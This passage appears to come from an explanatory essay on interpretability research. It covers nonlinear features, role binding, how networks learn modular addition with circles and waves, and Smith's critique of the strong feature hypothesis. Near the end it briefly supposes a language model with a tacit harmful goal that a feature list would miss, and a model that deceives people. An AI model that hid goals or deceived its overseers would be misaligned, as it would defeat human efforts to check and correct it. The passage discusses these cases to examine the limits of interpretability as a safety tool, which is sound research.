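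*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) most directly challenges the assumption that the contributions of different concepts add up. It examines two quantities, written μ and σ, the usual symbols for a mean and a spread. If their contributions added up, one could trace the curve for each separately and predict the activations for any combination. The predicted activations didn't match the real ones.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) goes further than Sharkey and colleagues, calling the claim that all features are universal, neatly separated directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It still recommends linear methods for concepts that behave roughly linearly over a useful range, and other methods for the rest.

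### Who bit whom

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" involve the same three concepts. A list of active features can't tell them apart, just as it can't tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. The layer needs something that marks who did what. One solution is to have a separate neuron, or group, for each combination of concept and role:

| Sentence | Dog as biter | Man as biter | Dog as bitten | Man as bitten |
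|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man bites dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This separates the sentences, but "dog" no longer corresponds to one group of neurons. The two dog neurons rarely fire together, so a search for neurons that co-fire would put them in different groups, as it probably would with InceptionV1's neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. A researcher who collected dog neurons only from sentences in which dogs do something would miss the ones that fire when something is done to a dog.

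Learning a separate group of neurons for each combination of noun and role would be wasteful, since 10,000 nouns in three roles would need 30,000 groups. A network could instead apply the same transformation to any noun that receives the action, for example by copying the noun's pattern to a different set of neurons. An autoencoder might still list "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" as unrelated features, because its list doesn't include the rule that connects them.

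A transformer can avoid the problem at first because each word has its own residual stream, so the information about the dog can stay with the word "dog". But to answer a question, the model has to gather information at the final word. In the weekday questions, the models copied the day to the final word in layers 15 to 17.

In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activations at the full stop. Swapping "usually" and "sometimes" changed the activations, even though the sentence still contained the same concepts. When a sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95 percent of the activations lined up with that day. The researchers varied which day came first, so the model can't just have been tracking the first day mentioned. It must have linked each adverb to its day before the full stop.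 The experiment was about uncertainty, though, and doesn't show how the model makes the link.

### An algorithm built from waves

Researchers can compare the features people would expect in a network trained on modular addition with the ones its algorithm uses. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so with 12 numbers, 9 + 5 = 2. People might expect the network to have a group of neurons for each number and another for each answer.

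Instead, as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* recounts, networks that learn the task well place the numbers on circles. On a 12-hour clock, each number is worth 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network can add the angles using only their sines and cosines:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5,

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

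The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2.

The units of this calculation are waves. Suppose a neuron follows a circle that goes round three times as fast, so that each step from one number to the next is a turn of 90 degrees. The neuron peaks at 0, 4 and 8. It is doing one simple job, although anyone who sorted its inputs by number would call it polysemantic. The concept "9" has no group of neurons of its own and is represented only by its position on each wave.

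After researchers found the waves, it took them several attempts to explain how the network's MLP multiplies them. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gave the first account. It checked every possible input and showed that multiplication described the result well, but it did not show how the neurons multiplied. A later hypothesis was that they subtracted one square from another, approximating the squares with straight lines. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* then found that the neurons approximate an integral of trigonometric functions. Researchers needed all this work to explain a tiny network with a known task, so a quick answer for a language model seems unlikely.

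Knowing a network's task also isn't enough to tell which algorithm it uses. Networks trained on modular addition can use either of two, nicknamed the "clock" and the "pizza". Finding a circle doesn't prove that the model uses it, either. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues on how Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts such as months. Its title reports that the model uses base-10 addition, even though the concepts may also lie on a circle. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments on weekdays and months, in which moving a point on the circle changed the answer. One possibility is that the model converts the position into an ordinary number before adding.

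### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, everything a network computes is an operation on linear features, each with a simple meaning, so a long enough list of features would describe the whole network. Smith accepts that many concepts have linear representations, but he disagrees that this means all of them do. He also doubts that everything with a role in the computation must make sense to people on its own.

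One of his examples is a program that repeats a step ten times and uses a variable to count the repetitions. The variable has a clear function but doesn't correspond to anything in the input, so looking at the inputs that make it high would explain little. A network could have features like this, and researchers who rank features by how well people can label their inputs would put them near the bottom.

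He also questions whether a network must have a feature for everything it knows. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess program might never move a knight illegally, yet have no part that explicitly represents the rule, because the rule results from how its many parts behave together. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible games favoured it. Researchers can find the decision inside the program, but perhaps no feature that contains the reasons for it. If a model had a harmful goal that was tacit in this way, someone could read a complete list of its features without finding the goal.

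Smith's argument shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common in language models. It counts most heavily against the hope of proving a model safe by listing its features and checking each one. Paulo and Belrose cite that hope as a reason for their experiment, but their results weaken it further because there is no single agreed list of features to check.

Features can still be useful when they aren't the variables the network computes with. Programmers often test software by dividing the possible inputs into classes that the program ought to treat alike and testing each class. The classes needn't match any variable in the code. Similarly, if a network treats all greyhounds alike and all poodles alike, a feature for each breed reduces an endless number of photographs to a manageable number of cases, even if the network computes with leg length and curliness.

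Such a description may fail outside the cases that researchers have checked. The greyhound feature would not help predict how the network responds to a curly-haired greyhound, but leg length and curliness might. An approximate dog feature is still good enough for finding dog photographs, and a feature that reveals one instance of deception is valuable even if the list of features is incomplete. But to show that a model never deceives anyone, researchers would need to know that the description still holds in situations they haven't tried.
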